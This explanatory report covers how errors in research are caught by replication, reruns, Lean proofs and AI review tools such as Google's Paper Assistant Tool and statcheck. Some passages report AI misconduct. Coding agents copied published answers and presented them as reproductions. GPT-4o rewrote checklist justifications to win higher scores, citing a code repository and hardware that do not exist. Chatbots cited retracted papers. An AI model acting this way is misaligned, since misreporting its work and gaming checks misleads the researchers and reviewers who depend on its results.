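AI tools can also bring retracted findings back into circulation. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots on 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. GPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. GPT-4o was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's low count may not mean it was more careful. The questions were designed to lead to retracted work, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower.

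AI tools made for researchers also cite retracted papers. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* tested four of them with questions based on 21 retracted papers (the AI Incident Database reproduces the article). Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus has since added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch. That should help with retracted papers, but not with the many papers containing fabricated references on which publishers have taken no action.

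## What rerunning, replication and machine-checked proof catch

Readers can report only the errors that are visible in a published paper. Others emerge when someone reruns the analysis, repeats the study with new data or, in mathematics, has a computer check every step of a proof. These methods catch different errors and take anywhere from hours to many years.

### Running the original code again

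Rerunning a paper's code on its original data used to fail more often than it worked. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* cites a team that tried to reproduce the results of 67 economics papers. It reproduced 33% without the authors' help and 43% with it. Another team tried 204 papers from *Science*. It could get the materials for only 44% and reproduced about 26% of the findings. Most of the failures were therefore due to missing materials.

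Attempts to reproduce results succeed more often where journals require data and code. The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to redo published social science, examined 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals, an effort that involved 347 people according to *PaperRepro* (2026). Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* that more than 85% of the published claims could be reproduced. They also ran robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with other defensible choices, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction.

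An earlier version of the study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reports coding errors in about 25% of articles, excluding trivial faults such as missing packages. If more than 85% of the articles reproduced and 25% contained coding errors, at least 10% must have reproduced despite containing errors. Rerunning the code for those articles produced the published results without exposing the errors, which someone had to find by reading the code.

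Rerunning the code exposes a reported number that it doesn't produce, such as one copied from the wrong table or from an older version of the analysis. This is useful for AI-written papers, because most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced belonged to a different experiment or run, and rerunning the right one would give a different answer.

The Institute's 85% comes from fields with unusually strict journals. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA, took papers from across the social and behavioural sciences. Saunders's *Half the Building Is Still Standing* cites SCORE's finding that 70.5% of papers reproduced precisely if their journal had a policy on sharing or checking data and code, compared with about 40% of other papers.

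### Finding bugs with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested whether AI helps people find coding errors in published studies. They first described the experiment in 2025, and the final version of the paper is *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). At seven one-day events in 2024, 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams. Each team received a social science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, list any coding errors and propose two robustness checks.

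The teams worked on 12 articles in total. Each event included two articles with errors that the organisers had already found but not made public. These errors were the original authors' own rather than planted, and included badly merged datasets, uncleaned variables, and control variables that differed between the code and the article.

The organisers assigned teams at random to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, data or code themselves.

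| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors (those that could in principle affect the result) as teams that could also use ChatGPT, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

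Surprisingly, adding ChatGPT made people worse at the most important task. They may have spent time on its suggestions instead of reading code, but the experiment did not test this. The gap also depended on the software. Human-only teams using the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group. The experiment covered only 12 articles, so a few that suited those teams may have raised the average considerably.

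The AI-led teams failed mainly by missing errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found no evidence that these teams reported more errors that weren't real. In interviews the following spring, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, though their measured times did not differ significantly from those of human-only teams.

Participants became co-authors of the paper no matter how well they did, so some may not have tried very hard. The bigger limitation is that the teams used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, through a chat window, and the AI-led teams often had to copy code and error messages back and forth by hand. A current agent can open the files, run the code and fix the errors itself.

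### What agents could do by 2026

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers, with 221 results to reproduce. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right, and every result right in 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the results right, and every result right in 35.8% of the papers. It often failed because it could not fix missing packages or file paths that existed only on the original authors' computers.

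These percentages are not directly comparable with the 37% for AI-led teams in 2024, because Alizadeh and colleagues used only results that had come out the same in three manual runs, plus ten that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing. Even so, Claude Code never failed to get a paper's code running, while most of the AI-led teams never reproduced their results.

Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks when they had only the data and code. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code was right on 63.3% of attempts and Codex on 90%. In the other attempts, they tended to take the answer from the paper and present it as a reproduction.

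Alizadeh and colleagues then asked the agents to try alternative analyses and choose the results closest to the published ones. Codex fell to 60% on the impossible tasks. Claude Code scored 70%, no worse than when it had only seen the paper, so access to the published numbers, not the leading instruction, seems to have lowered its score. The samples are small, with ten tasks and three runs, but a journal that uses an agent to rerun code would still be wise to hide the published results from it.

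In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) took 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had already reproduced and had agents write the analysis from scratch. The agents got the data, a description of the methods and blank versions of the results tables, but not the original code. The best set-up, GPT-5.4 in an open-source program called OpenCode, got the direction of an effect right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its estimates were within the original margin of error.

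Writing the analysis again can expose errors that a rerun would repeat, such as the loss of 2012. But a second agent might also choose an inner join, as the first did, and drop that year again.

A different answer does not mean that the original was wrong. Results most often disagreed because a paper described its own code incompletely or inaccurately. One article did not mention that its data recorded Democrats as party 200, so Claude Code assumed 100 and got different results. Kohler and colleagues used an AI model to trace the causes of such differences. People who checked a sample agreed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful but confirmed the stated cause in only 33 of the 49.

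When Kohler and colleagues repeated some of the runs with the same agent, between 25% and 32% of the paired estimates differed by more than the original margin of error. One mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, and an editor would want several independent attempts before writing to the authors.

Neither team asked its agents to look for coding errors, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 0.23 major errors per AI-led team. Today's agents would very probably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly all the altered claims in Queen and colleagues' test when it had the analysis records, though checking a report against its records is easier than noticing that an analysis is wrong.

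### Leakage in machine-learning studies

Reviewers in many fields have passed papers with data leakage, the mixing of test data into a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise a disease in scans and tests it on 1,000 more. The model is right about 70% of the scans from new patients. But 300 of the test scans come from patients whose other scans were in the training data, and it gets 95% of those right because it has learned to recognise the patients. The measured accuracy is:

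0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%

The hospital would expect 77.5% and get 70%. Anyone who reran the code would get 77.5% again, because the same scans would end up in the same groups.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) gathered reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They later extended the list to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only known cases, so they don't measure what share of machine-learning papers have leakage. Researchers made most of these errors while building their own predictive models, and language models were not involved.

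Kapoor and Narayanan also redid studies that try to predict civil wars. Several had found that complex machine-learning models were far better at this than logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models had no substantial advantage, so the error had changed the conclusion of the research.

Testing the hospital's model on new patients would show that its reported accuracy was too high, but someone would still have to look at how the code had divided the scans to find out why.

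### Repeating a study with new data

Replication can also expose results that arose by chance. Kucharski's correlation in simulated noise had a p-value of 0.019. Rerunning the code would give the same p-value, but the same test on new noise would have only a 2.5% chance of finding a significant correlation in the same direction.

Many published findings fail to replicate. *Can a Good Theory Be Built Using Bad Ingredients?* describes a 2015 project in which 270 researchers repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated the findings of about a third. The SCORE programme has since covered more fields. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The replications produced a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper is counted once.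 For about 10% of the papers, the effect was significant in the opposite direction, and the rest showed no clear effect.

The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A typical effect therefore went from explaining about 6% of the variation in an outcome to about 1%. Some shrinkage was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results, which by chance overestimate effects more often than they underestimate them.

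Replication is slow. SCORE tested papers published between 2009 and 2018 and released its results in April 2026, when every paper had been in print for more than seven years. That is far longer than publishers typically take to retract a paper. The papers also all predate ChatGPT, so SCORE's rates don't measure the reliability of AI-assisted research. With a similar delay, the rate for papers from 2024 would be published in the early 2030s.

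Agents might shorten the wait for some replications. Many of the SCORE replications used existing data that the original authors had not analysed, and they succeeded about as often as those that collected new data. An agent could do much of the work in a replication that uses existing data, but it would help less with an experiment that has to recruit several hundred people.

### Why a failed replication seldom identifies the error

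When a replication gives a different result, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the cause is an error in the original, chance or a real difference between the samples. The replication may also have a bug of its own.

Even choosing what to repeat requires judgement. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as its example of a president. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the better choice depends on why the original effect occurred. If the replication fails, the original researchers can reasonably argue that the other choice would have been fairer.

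Researchers also disagree about what counts as failure. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to their results, and the share of successful replications ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined most of these definitions in *Evaluation of replication success*, using sample sizes typical of SCORE, and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded. When they combined each pair of studies, they found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method, so many "failed" replications may reflect real effects that are smaller than first reported.

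A small coding error has almost no chance of standing out against this much noise. Imagine that dropping 2012 changed the correlation between rainfall and yield by 0.05. The standard error of the difference between two correlations, each based on n independent years, is roughly:

√(2 ÷ (n − 3))

With 30 years in each study, that is 0.27, more than five times the size of the error. Each study would need about 6,300 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, whereas counting the rows would reveal the error at once.

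Replication is good at showing that a finding is unreliable but bad at showing which step went wrong. It can also miss a serious bug if the new team reuses the original analysis code.

### What Lean verifies

Mathematicians can leave much less room for dispute about a proof by redoing it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The author, who may be a person or an AI model, writes definitions, a statement and a proof of that statement. A small program at the core of Lean then checks that every step follows from the definitions, a short list of basic axioms and theorems it has already checked. A proof that relies on a sign error will fail this check, even if the step looks plausible or its author is famous.

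Authors can leave gaps in unfinished work with the command "sorry", but Lean warns about them, and anyone can have it list the assumptions behind a theorem. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, it will accept a proof that every whole number which is both even and odd is prime, because no such number exists to make the statement false. The same problem can be harder to spot when a long definition contains two conditions that no object can satisfy together.

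Lean's conventions can also mislead people. In its natural numbers, which start at zero, 3 minus 5 equals 0, so a formula may mean something different in Lean than it does on paper. AI audits of the *Annals of Mathematics* dataset showed that specialists miss mistakes in formal statements.

Even when a formal statement is correct, people can misunderstand what its proof has established. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17. As Gusev and Bernal Neira explain, the result concerns a fluid driven by an outside force. Most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without one. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted "the Navier–Stokes proof" could easily think it settled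 that version.

People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is much less work than reading the proof. In the Navier–Stokes case, the accompanying report is 166 pages long. Gusev and Bernal Neira list comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim among the tasks left to human reviewers. The report may also contain mistakes that the Lean proof does not, since Lean checks only the code.

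### Errors in proofs that people and models wrote

Formalising old mathematics can reveal errors that readers missed. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff completed the formal one in 24 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company's account of the work, reports that it exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. None can have made the theorem false, because the agents completed a proof. But the errors had stayed in print in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics, which suggests that readers do not reliably find small mistakes in a long argument.

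A model produced OpenAI's 722 manuscripts far faster than people could read them. According to Retraction Watch, the manuscripts cover 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, 0.4% of the total, over a single sign error. That percentage is not an error rate, because it includes only problems found within a day and one mistake is counted three times. According to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. For those, readers can concentrate on the formal statements. The rest need someone to follow the argument line by line, or a model to translate it into Lean.

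A model can also find a flaw in an ordinary proof without translating it. The cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted a preprint on SNARGs, which are short certificates that a long computation was done correctly. Earlier constructions needed idealised or untestable assumptions, or methods too demanding to use in practice. Guan and Yogev seemed to have built one from a standard assumption in lattice cryptography, and their colleagues celebrated. A few days later, Guan announced that the proof contained a bug they did not know how to fix. They removed the main claim and kept some other results.

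Google's Gemini had found the bug. zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* describes how the model had to review the paper, criticise its own review, and repeat the cycle. It also raised less relevant points, and it is unclear whether any of them were false. zkSecurity acknowledges that a single success does not show how often the method works. But one correct objection can be enough. Guan and Yogev did not need to trust Gemini, because they could check the step it criticised and see that it failed.

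Something similar happened in physics when Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer, for *TheoPhysEval* (2026). The model got 49 right, including several that were counted as wrong until mistakes were found in the experts' solutions.

When two calculations of a well-defined quantity disagree, at least one contains a mistake, and comparing them line by line should find it, whereas two surveys can disagree even if both teams did everything correctly.

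### How far mechanical checking extends to data

The sign error took a day to surface and the cryptography bug a few days, while *Scientific Reports* took 43 months to retract its paper on the exploding asteroid. One reason for the difference is that a proof contains everything needed to check it, so a reader does not have to request data from the authors or know what they did in the laboratory. Another is that mathematicians agree on what would settle a dispute, and an author cannot answer an objection to a proof by saying that the sample was different.

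Errors also tend to be caught sooner when a result attracts attention. OpenAI's manuscripts and the SNARG preprint made striking claims that many experts wanted to examine. The errors in the classification of finite simple groups lasted much longer, although mathematicians had the same rules for checking them. Mechanical checking is fast once it starts, but someone must first decide that the result is worth translating or testing.

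A computer can check parts of an empirical paper just as quickly. It can rerun the code, recompute a p-value or confirm that the numbers in the text match those in the tables. Researchers can also specify in code what a correct analysis should look like. In the rainfall study, one line could have stopped the program if the merged table did not contain all thirty years. The agent's first run would then have failed visibly.

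Like a formal statement in Lean, that line protects only against the mistake its author thought of. A test for thirty rows would pass a table in which the model had kept 2012 but attached the rainfall from 2013. Rewriting the analysis independently can catch some mistakes that nobody anticipated. This takes little effort now that agents can do it, although people still have to investigate the disagreements.

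Some parts of empirical work have no mechanical test. A program cannot tell from a spreadsheet whether participants answered honestly, or whether students in one city resemble the population a paper describes. If a rain gauge leaked, every rerun and every rewritten analysis would use the same wrong rainfall figures. Only a separate measurement, such as one from a second gauge in the next field, could reveal the error.

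## What happened when checks were moved before submission or review

Some journals and conferences have tried to catch errors before reviewers or readers see a paper. The strongest evidence that this reduces published errors comes from two mechanical measures: checking reported p-values and requiring authors to provide their data and code. Thousands of papers have received AI feedback, and most authors who answered surveys liked it, but the surveys cannot show whether those papers were published with fewer errors.

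### How Google's Paper Assistant Tool works

The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) checks a manuscript section by section and gives the authors private feedback. Each section is a group of pages on one theme, such as theory or experiments. Sections can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive, so a theorem can be checked with its proof in the appendix. Each section gets a light, medium or high computing budget, depending on how dense and complex it is.

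Jayaram and colleagues chose this design because a model that reads a long paper in a single pass can run out of room to work through the proofs. Running it many times on the whole paper would add false alarms, and the runs might all concentrate on the same sections.

In a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers, PAT found 26 of 29 known errors in equations or proofs, while the same model given a single prompt found 16. With the single prompt, the model accepted a false claim in a paper on Banach spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

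Jayaram and colleagues conclude that authors using PAT would have caught nearly all of these errors. That assumes the authors would have recognised the right criticism in each report, and the test did not count the false alarms in those reports. The conference pilots used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the detection rate may not apply to them.

### The STOC and ICML pilots

The first pilot took place in November 2025 at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), where papers consist largely of proofs. Researchers had opted in more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the experiment, according to *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025).

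The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) followed in January 2026 with a version that also criticised experiments. It covered about 4,500 papers in 12 days and drew 869 survey replies, as Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, report. These were the main answers from authors:

| | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
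| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a significant theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | not reported | 31% |

The ICML figure for theory gaps covers only authors whose papers contained theory, and the figure for new experiments covers only authors whose papers had experimental results. Jayaram and colleagues think theory gaps were more common at ICML because it is not a theory conference and its authors may be less rigorous with proofs.

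Some of the errors were serious. One team said PAT had found an "embarrassingly simple bug" that had escaped them for months. They fixed it, but had to change and add seven or eight pages of technical material. STOC reviewers rarely check proofs in full, so the bug could easily have reached print.

The feedback also contained many false statements. About 44% of the STOC respondents did not consider it even mostly factual, although 93% called it very or mostly helpful. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say it was still helpful because the authors were experts who could pick out the correct parts. A student, or a researcher using mathematics from another field, might find that harder.

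The ICML results are less consistent on how helpful authors found the tool. The retrospective reports that 73.3% of 869 respondents rated it very or mostly helpful, while the later paper on PAT gives 90.7% of 733. If those 733 were among the 869, leaving people out cannot explain the difference, because the number who rated it helpful rose from about 637 to about 665. The two reports may have grouped the answers differently.

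### Why satisfied authors are weak evidence

Authors who found a serious error had more reason to answer the survey. If each reply concerned a different paper, the survey covers about 19% of the papers. In the extreme case where none of the other authors found a theory gap, the true rate would be about 7% instead of 35.4%. The true rate is probably higher than 7%, but the survey doesn't show how much higher. The users were also volunteers, whose papers made up less than a fifth of ICML's 24,371 submissions, and people who worried about their proofs may have been more likely to try the tool.

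Even a perfect count of corrected drafts would not measure the effect on published errors. Authors might have found some of the mistakes themselves before the deadline, and reviewers might have found others or rejected the paper for different reasons. Repairs can also introduce mistakes. PAT ran only once on each manuscript, so a team that rewrote eight pages just before the deadline would have submitted them unchecked.

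Offering feedback to a random half of the authors who asked for it would give a much better answer. The organisers could then have people who did not know which group a paper was in look for errors in the final versions. If 10% of the papers would normally contain a serious error and the feedback lowered this to 7%, the trial would need about 1,350 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ICML had more than enough volunteers, but finding people to check that many papers would be difficult.

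ICML ran a randomised experiment on its reviewers that year, assigning some to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited use (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Which policy reviewers were given had almost no effect on scores or decisions, but reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban reported using a model anyway.

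A lottery for author feedback would have a similar weakness, since authors who lost could use another model. One ICML author had paid a competitor for two rounds of feedback before trying PAT. The lottery would therefore measure what PAT adds to the tools authors already use, which may be less than its benefit to someone with no AI help.

### NeurIPS, ICLR and the public release

NeurIPS offered Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to authors in the week before its abstract deadline of 4 May 2026. The new version had better search, compared each paper with related work, and assessed its strengths and weaknesses. In *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues promised to publish the results of an author survey.

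The announcement of the next programme, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues' *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, gives one figure from NeurIPS. It says that 54.4% of respondents reported "an improvement in performance". This is not a count of errors, and the announcement does not define performance. The phrase could mean that the tool worked better than before or that it improved the authors' papers.

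Authors submitting to ICLR 2027 could use PAT from 11 to 18 September 2026. The organisers again planned a voluntary survey, which will have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones.

A controlled trial has since become harder to run because Google released a successor, Deep Review, to the public on 14 October 2026, and organisers can no longer keep a comparison group from using it. By that date, the pilots had covered more than 15,000 manuscripts, according to *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026). A review takes 10 to 20 minutes and attaches its comments to the relevant passages.

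Some economics journals use Refine.ink, a commercial review tool, when authors submit papers. Researchers could evaluate its use by comparing how errors changed in these journals after they adopted it with how errors changed in similar journals that did not.

### Statcheck in peer review

Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline in Statistical-Reporting Inconsistencies*, studied two psychology journals that had started running statcheck on manuscripts, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, and matched each with a similar journal that had not. They extracted more than 147,000 statistics from over 7,000 articles published in the four journals before and after the change.

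The comparison journals matter because reporting might have improved everywhere. In an invented example, the share of inconsistent p-values falls from 10% to 4% in a journal that uses statcheck and from 10% to 8% in its match. Two percentage points of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, and the other four might be due to the program. Nuijten and Wicherts found a considerably steeper decline in the journals that used statcheck, both for inconsistencies overall and for the more serious ones, where the recomputed p-value falls on the other side of 0.05.

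This is much better evidence than an author survey because it counts errors in published articles. However, the journals chose to adopt statcheck, and they may have tightened other standards at the same time. Nuijten and Wicherts also used statcheck to measure the outcome, so they could not tell whether authors had corrected the right number.

Suppose an author obtains t = 2.30 with 28 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.029, but mistypes t as 2.10. Statcheck will report a mismatch, because t = 2.10 corresponds to p = 0.045. If the author changes the p-value to 0.045 instead of correcting t, statcheck will no longer report a mismatch, but the article will contain two wrong numbers instead of one. Most authors presumably check the original output, but the journals' improved scores would include articles by any who did not.

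### Requiring data and code

The journal *Management Science* has required authors to provide data and code since 2019. More than 700 reviewers helped to test nearly 500 of its articles for *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Before the policy, 12% of articles came with materials, and the reviewers could fully or largely reproduce 55% of those, or about 7% of all articles from the period. Under the policy, they fully or largely reproduced 68% of all articles, and more than 95% of those where they could get the data and had suitable hardware and software.

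The rise from 7% to 68% mostly shows that readers can now check the work, since some of the older articles without materials might have reproduced if anyone had been able to try. The rise from 55% to 95% comes closer to measuring correctness. But authors who shared code voluntarily before 2019 were probably more careful than average, which would make the policy's effect look smaller. The comparison also lacks a matched journal without the policy, so other changes in research practice could explain part of the improvement.

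Since 2019, a team under the American Economic Association's data editor, Lars Vilhuber, has rerun authors' code before publication when it can get the data. *The Reproducibility of Economics Research* (Herbert, Kingi and colleagues, 2021) audited articles published in one of the association's journals before this policy. The auditors fully reproduced about 42% of the 162 articles they could attempt and partly reproduced a similar share.

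We would learn little from the association's own success rate since then, because its authors have to fix whatever the team finds before the paper appears. An outside audit is more informative. The closest one is by the Institute for Replication, which found that more than 85% of claims in leading economics and political science journals could be reproduced, though the audit covers several journals with different rules.

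Code can reproduce the published numbers and still contain errors, as it did in some of the Institute's articles. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, reports that a World Bank team has released instructions for an AI agent meant to catch such errors. The agent reads an author's code without changing it and goes through more than 60 checks. A journal could run the agent alongside its usual rerun of the code. The journal would have to count coding errors in its articles before and after it starts using the agent to find out whether fewer are published, which takes far more work than counting inconsistent p-values.

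### Rules against fabricated references

ICLR and arXiv have tried to stop fabricated references with penalties. For its 2026 conference, ICLR treated them as a violation of its code of ethics and rejected affected papers without review. It used AI-text detectors to choose papers for a closer look, but acted only after an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees reviewers, found concrete evidence. Reviewers who posted reviews with hallucinated references or false claims could have their own submissions rejected.

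ICLR did not say in its announcement how many papers it had rejected, but it promised another post about them. That number would measure how strictly the conference enforced its rule. It could be low even if the policy succeeded, because authors may respond to a strict rule by checking their references.

arXiv bans authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Such evidence includes invented references, placeholder data and a chatbot's comments left in the text. Tay notes that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced the terms on X and not on a formal page. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's paper only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it, but peer review left about 85% of fabricated references in place in the audit of bioRxiv preprints.

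The published audits end too early to show whether these rules worked. If fabricated references became rarer on arXiv after the announcement, better models could be the reason. Comparing arXiv with a preprint server that had no such ban would help separate the effect of the ban from that of better models, as the comparison with matched journals did for statcheck.

Both sets of rules require strong evidence because software often flags real references. Tay used a reference checker on 100 references from reports by two AI search tools, Consensus and Undermind. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works. Some had no DOI, while others had a changed word in the title or the wrong first author.

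If each genuine reference had an independent 7% chance of being flagged, a paper with 40 genuine references would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.93⁴⁰) of at least one false alarm. Automatically rejecting papers with flagged references would therefore reject nearly all such papers. The 7% rate comes from a small, informal test of references with incomplete data, so it may be lower for lists that authors have prepared carefully. Still, asking an author to explain a flagged reference is much safer than rejecting the paper.

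A search tool can also check references before the author sees them. Tay describes how it can retrieve real papers, have a model cite them by label, and use ordinary code to reject any label that doesn't match a retrieved paper. Torres describes PaperRaven, a literature tool by Aaron Clauset that likewise rejects any reference it cannot confirm in a public database. None of Tay's 100 references was invented, though the true rate of invented references could still be as high as about 3%.

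In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis first suggests embedding official citation data in each paper so that software can compare it with the registry. But he thinks that policing references treats only a symptom. He argues that long reference lists mainly served to show that an author knew the literature, and that AI can now produce them with almost no effort. He proposes that journals ask for fewer references and a saved record of the literature search. This would leave fewer references to fabricate, but it would also give readers fewer leads to the earlier work behind a claim.

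### How authors adapt

Authors may learn to satisfy a check without improving the research. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an assistant that compared papers with the conference's 15-question checklist. Authors answer each question, such as whether they report error bars, and justify the answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 cases in which someone submitted the same paper to the assistant twice. In 39 of them, the author had rewritten at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length.

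The assistant may have encouraged longer answers. It told every author to improve at least eight of the 15 answers. Of the 35 respondents who described their planned changes, 14 said they would expand their checklist justifications, while only six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing to the paper. Fuller justifications can help reviewers find information, but they don't correct errors in the analysis.

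Goldberg and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions to get better scores, without changing the papers. After three attempts, the average score had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications linked to a code repository that did not exist or described hardware that the paper never mentioned, and the assistant gave them full marks. Authors who used the assistant had little reason to cheat, because only they saw the results. They would have much more reason if a journal used the scores to decide which papers to review.

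Both the assistant and the model whose fabrications it missed were versions of GPT-4, and a current model might catch more fabrications. But no checker, however capable, can verify a claim about hardware or data from the text alone. Plausible writing is less likely to get an error past Statcheck, which recalculates the result.

Authors may also check their own work less once they know a tool will read it, though there is little direct evidence on this. The STOC authors apparently examined PAT's criticisms carefully, but they were experts trying something new, and people may become less careful as a tool becomes routine. Many authors already check little. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay cites, 41.5% copied formatted references into their papers without checking them.

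The danger is greatest for errors that the tool cannot see. Suppose half of a paper's errors are visible in the manuscript and half are hidden in code or data. Authors normally catch 50% of both kinds. A tool catches 60% of the visible errors they miss and none of the hidden ones. These are the shares of errors that would survive:

| | Visible errors | Hidden errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
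| No tool | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tool, authors check as before | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Tool, authors catch only 20% themselves | 32% | 80% | 56% |

In the last row, the manuscript has fewer visible errors than it would have had without the tool, but more errors in total. The dropped year would be among the hidden ones. The authors would probably still say in a survey that they were satisfied, because they would see the mistakes the tool caught but not the ones they had stopped looking for. The numbers are invented, and an author who checked only slightly less carefully would still have fewer errors in total than without the tool. A journal can reduce the risk by checking the code as well as the text.

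Faster checking could also lead authors to submit more papers. If feedback removed 30% of the errors from each paper but the number of papers rose by half, total errors would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), and reviewers would have more papers to read. Submissions to ICML doubled between 2025 and 2026, but PAT is unlikely to have caused this, because ICML offered it only in the last two weeks before the deadline. Nika Haghtalab, a NeurIPS programme chair, told Buntz that AI had already made it easier to produce polished papers with little substance. She expects feedback before submission to save reviewers' time. That will depend partly on how many weak papers authors improve and how many they decide not to submit.

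## Whether catching errors earlier costs less

There is little evidence that errors generally cause more harm and work the later they are found, though most arguments for checking research before submission depend on this claim. It is probably true of serious errors in widely read papers. But as a general rule, it also leaves out the time people spend on false alarms.

### A rule from software engineering

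The claim that catching errors earlier costs less comes from software engineering. Barry Boehm reported it in 1976 and made it famous in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, with data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. By his figures, a mistake in the requirements, the description of what a program should do, costs 1 unit to fix while people are still writing them, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. The reasoning is that one sentence in the requirements can determine hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and pages of the manual, so a late change affects all of them.

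In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every later citation they found to Boehm's book or related papers. Of the nine entries in one table of supporting "studies", only Boehm's contained real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples. Many websites instead credit the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" with finding that late bugs cost 100 times as much. Hillel Wayne writes in the newsletter Computer Things that no such study exists. According to *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit's entry on the origin of the figures, the institute was a corporate training programme and did no research.

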